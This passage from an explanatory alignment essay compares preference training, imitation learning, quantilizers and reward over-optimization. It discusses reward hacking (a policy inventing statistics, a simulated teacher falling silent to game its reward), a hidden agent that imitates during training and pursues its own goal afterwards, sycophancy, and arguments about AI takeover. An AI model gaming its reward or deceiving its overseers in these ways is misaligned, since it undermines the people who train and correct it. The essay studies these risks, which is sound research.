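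A gap of that size affected later training. Lin and colleagues ran two more rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model, using either a separate reward model or the implicit one to label the model's new answers. The model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1 to 13.9 percent with the separate reward model, but only to 11.1 percent with the implicit one.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* describes an experiment in which the weakness on reworded answers was extreme. The researchers wrote four answers agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, and trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still perfect, but the implicit one was right only about 2 percent of the time. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, so the implicit model was consistently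 ranking paraphrased disagreement above paraphrased agreement.

A separate reward model scores the hidden state, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The implicit reward is instead a sum over specific tokens, and raising the probability of one way to begin an agreeing answer lowers the probability of other ways.

The same researchers argue that having to write answers as well as judge them isn't the cause. They trained a model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The model's implicit reward classified new routes with 99.3 percent accuracy, slightly better than a separate reward model, even though the model couldn't produce a single correct route.

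With ordinary data, the implicit reward did worse on paraphrased and translated answers, but as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code. This only partly agrees with Lin and colleagues, who found a disadvantage even when the main change was from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news. Both results suggest that a standard such as meeting the strongest objection would be hard to teach, because people can satisfy it in many different words.

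### Is the generated text what counts?

Users see what a model writes, not the probabilities it gives to texts written by others. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and point out that a model could learn to classify preference pairs very well while writing poorly.

Researchers tracked a Pythia 2.8B model's ranking accuracy and its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, during DPO. Early on, the two rose together. Once the model had moved far from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. Training harder to correct the rankings would have made this model's answers worse.

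Even a model that had learned the judges' reward perfectly could fail the test, because the best RLHF policy sometimes keeps the reference model's order when the judges preferred the other answer. Low ranking accuracy refutes the claim that preference training makes preferred texts more probable than rejected ones, but the model may still have learned a preference. The implicit reward's failure on paraphrases is stronger evidence that it didn't, because the implicit reward removes the reference model's influence.

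DPO can also fail when judged by the text a model generates. The models refused less often after training, even though every label that distinguished a refusal from compliance favored the refusal. A win rate measured on everyday requests could easily have missed this, so a test of generated text has to include the kinds of prompts that the preference was about.

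## Is a model that copies safer than one that optimizes?

A faithful copy of an acceptable demonstrator would be safer than a model that maximizes an imperfect score, because training would not push the copy toward anything the demonstrator wouldn't do. But the copy would share the demonstrator's faults, and no training method produces a perfect copy. A model that optimizes a score learned from preferences can correct those faults and handle situations nobody demonstrated. However, the further training moves it from its starting point, the more it tends to exploit errors in the score.

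### The case for copying

Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to answers that cite statistics, whether or not the statistics are real. A policy trained to raise its score will learn to invent them. SFT on careful answers doesn't encourage this, because it trains the policy to imitate those answers, and inventing statistics would make the imitation less accurate.

In *Against mimicry*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano says the main advantage of a copycat is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do." This would rule out most catastrophes without anyone having to list them in advance.

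Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply the argument to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. A model that took control and accepted extinction would be easy to distinguish from a human, and imitation training works to remove such differences. The argument is narrow and does not rule out lying or fraud, since people do both and a faithful imitator could too.

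### Quantilizers

A quantilizer combines copying with a limited amount of optimization. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper. It starts with a trusted base distribution of actions, such as what people would do, and samples at random from the fraction q of that distribution with the highest scores. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

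Actions in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, and all others drop to zero. For any cost c that is never negative, the expected cost therefore satisfies

average of c under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · average of c under the base distribution

This holds even if nobody knows the cost function. Suppose people take a disastrous action once in a million decisions, at a cost of $10 million, for an average of $10 per decision. If that action gets the highest score, a maximizer would take it every time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have an average cost of at most $1,000 per decision. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, quantilizing is the optimal strategy among those that limit costs in this way.

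Copying the winners of judged pairs has a similar limit, since it can at most double an answer's probability. RLHF's limit is much looser. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, the best policy can make an answer up to 22,000 times as likely.

Limiting the KL divergence doesn't provide the same protection, because it restricts an average over actions rather than the largest increase in any one action's probability. If a policy takes an action 10 percent of the time that has a one-in-a-trillion chance under the base distribution, and otherwise follows that distribution, its KL divergence from the base is about 2.4 nats (units based on natural logarithms). A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a higher divergence, 4.6 nats, yet it never makes any action more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

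A quantilizer's guarantee is only as good as its base distribution, and it weakens over repeated decisions. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes ten decisions separately, a particular sequence of actions can become 100¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. According to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, an AI research organization, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

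### Imitators that ask for help

A learned imitator can be wrong about what the demonstrator would do. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) propose an imitator that considers several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator, so it acts on its own less often when the models disagree.

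Suppose two models of how someone answers the immigration question remain plausible. One predicts a 70/30/0 split between two-sided, open-gates and closed-gates answers, and the other predicts 60/35/5. The imitator gives a two-sided answer 60 percent of the time and an open-gates answer 30 percent of the time. It never gives a closed-gates answer on its own, and it asks for help the remaining 10 percent of the time.

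A parameter α determines how implausible a model must become before the imitator ignores it. If the imitator initially gives the true model weight w, the probability that it never ignores that model is at least 1 − α/w. With w at one in a million and α at one in a billion, this is at least 99.9 percent. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the imitator asks for help less often over time. As long as it keeps considering the true model, events that would be extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator, although the bound tightens slowly.

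A simulated travel agent illustrates the method. Its three clients quit if restaurant recommendations don't match their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models to consider. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit.

The proofs assume that the true demonstrator is among the candidate models, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge is unrealistic in many settings. Developers would also have to estimate w to choose a suitable α.

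### Where mimicry breaks down

Christiano's main objection concerns imitators that lack some of the demonstrator's abilities. In *Against mimicry*, a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds 95 percent of the time and knocks them over the other 5 percent. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them but can knock them over the same way the person does, so by several natural measures it mimics the person best by always failing.

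Minimizing reverse KL favors a robot that always fails over one that sometimes stacks the blocks slowly, even though anyone would want the slow stacking. The person fails 5% of the time, so a robot that always fails has a divergence from the person of log(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. Any slow stacking makes the divergence infinite, because the person never stacks slowly. Language models can fail in a similar way, as when Gudibande and colleagues' models copied ChatGPT's confident style without its accuracy.

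Christiano's fallback is to maximize a measure such as a rater's score for how well an action achieves what the person intended. In *How common is imitation?*, he adds that the main difficulty with scaling up imitation is that it may stop working, leading developers to replace it or add other methods. The risk that it becomes dangerous is a lesser difficulty.

Small errors can also compound over long tasks. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe, that an imitator that errs at a rate ε in situations the demonstrator encounters can have an expected error of up to T²ε over T steps. With one error per 10,000 actions and a task of 100 steps, the bound is 1, compared with 0.01 if mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes. A different training procedure achieves the smaller bound when the imitator can recover from its errors.

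Even a perfect copy would preserve human faults, including common misconceptions.

### Does predicting people make a model like them?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what people write can be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes. A model has to factor the product to predict the primes. Similarly, an actress can predict a person's mistakes without being as prone to mistakes herself. Yudkowsky concludes that training on human text doesn't limit a model to human ability, and that it would be surprising if the model thought as humans do.

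Readers mostly accepted the first conclusion but disputed the second. One objected that the argument describes the training task but doesn't establish what kind of system the training produces. The same reader thought the question had become less relevant because developers also use synthetic data and RLHF.

Copying could be unsafe if a model matches people on familiar prompts by means that lead to inhuman behavior elsewhere. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger suggests how this could happen. People decide partly by planning, so a good imitator should learn to plan, and planning is a form of optimization.

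Cohen and Hutter reply that human planning is limited and somewhat lazy, and that nobody plans by first taking over the world, so a model that learned to plan without such limits would fit the data worse. They also point out that a planning routine inside an imitator produces a plan to help predict what a person would do. Nothing in the argument shows that the model would carry out the plan.

They respond similarly to the concern that a hidden agent might imitate people during training and pursue its own goal afterward. During training, that agent would only approve the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating. A fixed rule could do the same, so training would probably replace the agent with one. They admit that this argument is not conclusive. Their replies also assume that training finds a model that generalizes as people do, but emergent misalignment shows that it sometimes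 does not.

### What learned preferences add

A rater who watched the robot would prefer slow stacking to knocking the blocks over, even though no demonstration showed slow stacking. Similarly, judges can prefer a correct answer to a misconception that many people repeat.

Sometimes a system can infer a goal from behavior that fails to achieve it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends modeling people as making reasonable use of limited time and attention. A system could then recognize what a failed plan was meant to achieve and help the person achieve it, whereas an imitator would reproduce the failure. The paper suggests this assumption may avoid the problem of separating values from irrationality, although it too has to come from outside the observed behavior.

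They also grant that reward functions are useful because they are compact and, unlike a list of someone's comparisons, can guide new choices.

### The cost of optimizing an imperfect reward

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage at which raising the proxy reward, the one used in training, lowers the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained proxy models on its judgments, optimized policies against those proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

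The true reward at first rose as the policy moved away from its starting point, then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. The peak comes at log d = a/b − 1. By the time the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large as at the peak, the entire gain has disappeared. The proxy reward meanwhile kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to d. With a = 1, b = 0.4 and a proxy reward equal to d, the pattern looks like this:

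| KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 148 | 12.2 | about 0 |

A developer who watched only the proxy reward would see steady progress throughout. Gao and colleagues found that the constants change smoothly with the size of the reward model, so one can predict the height of the peak.

DPO can also over-optimize, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality and finds that the same formula fits DPO and related methods. Its typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop over-optimization, and may have made it worse. Smaller models and models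 with smaller KL budgets also extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length.

The 2026 paper *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of preference comparisons without finding an explicit law for its effect, and raises the question of how large a KL divergence a given preference dataset can support. A developer who knew the answer could decide how far to optimize before seeing the true reward fall.

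### Why staying near an imitator may not help

The KL penalty in RLHF is meant to keep a policy close to acceptable behavior by keeping it close to a reference model. The reference model only approximately imitates the demonstrators, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the reference model while moving far from the demonstrators' behavior.

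Suppose the demonstrators never do X, but the reference model does X 1 percent of the time. The forward KL divergence from the demonstrators to the reference model is only 0.01 nats, so SFT has little left to correct. A policy that always does X has an infinite KL divergence from the demonstrators, but its divergence from the reference model is 4.6 nats, which many training runs would allow.

More training data may not solve this. A careful imitator can't rule out that a demonstrator would start following some simple new rule after an event that has never happened. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that, for an idealized imitator, the KL divergence added by switching to a high-reward policy after such an event depends on how complex the event and the goal are, not directly on the amount of training data. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but they run out extremely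 slowly.

In an experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned more reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The reference model was Mixtral's base model, and the teacher's KL divergence from it was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once the silence had begun, the reference model also predicted that it would continue. It takes 10 nats to always produce a behavior that the reference model produces in about one of every 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond this way.

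GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat policy's 85 percent of the time, and to the 20-nat policy's 89 percent. The reward was deliberately crude, and the researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because it had learned too little. The experiment shows that a KL limit can permit extreme behavior, but not how often this happens with a better reward.

In theory, the remedy is to use a cautious imitator as the reference model. Such an imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the true demonstrator would, as long as its set of plausible demonstrators includes the true one. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, and will never do something the demonstrator never does. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows a practical way to build one.

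### Are preferences the right target?

A perfectly learned preference could still be a poor guide to someone's values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize the "preferentist" approach to alignment, which treats people as approximately maximizing their preferences and treats maximizing expected utility as the standard of rationality. Its goal is for AI systems to satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

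A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reasons, and people often construct it from several values when they have to choose. Some values may also have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a choice between a democracy where one risks poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone might prefer neither without finding them equally good, and a small improvement to one wouldn't settle the choice. A single score can't represent this, because two options scored this way are either ranked or equal.

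The problem seems common in alignment research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers and finds that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. The IEAI, an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, makes a similar point about most AI systems deployed at scale (2026).

One reply is that a reward function can include values such as honesty and helpfulness as separate features and weigh them against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in this but think it isn't enough, because it still assumes that people can always trade one value for another. Judging whether an answer is helpful also requires working out what the user wanted to achieve, which is harder than detecting a feature of the text.

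Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards. Developers could still use preference training by asking judges which answer better meets an agreed standard, instead of which one they like, and training on the resulting pairs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade values against each other. Judges would still need a way to say that two answers can't be ranked, which the Bradley-Terry model doesn't provide.

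Their criticism doesn't favor using copying to choose the target, because demonstrations usually show no more of the reasons behind people's choices than comparisons do. But they think language models may learn roughly what words like "helpful" and "honest" mean by imitating human text, so imitation could supply concepts that preference labels lack.

### Which arguments need a true imitator?

Cohen and Hutter's argument about extinction depends on the model being hard to distinguish from a human. SFT aims for this, though a real model may fall short. Training with a preference loss on source-labeled pairs may not aim for it at all. On such pairs, DPO's implicit reward measures who wrote a text, so the model has a score to exploit. With fixed rejected answers and a small β, even a minority view among the demonstrators can become the model's usual answer, so we can't predict such a model's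 behavior from what the demonstrators would do.

The quantilizer's bound on harm holds for any base distribution, but it limits harm only relative to that distribution. If the base is a learned model that takes a certain action 1 percent of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take that action every time, even if no demonstrator ever would. Cautious imitation can allow for uncertainty about the demonstrator, but its guarantee fails if none of its candidate models is correct.

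Christiano's block-stacking example and the problem of compounding errors apply only to imperfect imitators, so they are objections to any training that merely resembles imitation. A perfect imitator would still reproduce human faults as often as its demonstrators do, and preference training that labels responses by their source can amplify those faults, as it did with sycophancy in Olmo 3.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the training task, so it applies to pretraining and SFT even when the resulting model imitates poorly. Over-optimization can occur whenever training pushes a policy to score higher on a flawed measure, including a measure learned from demonstrations.
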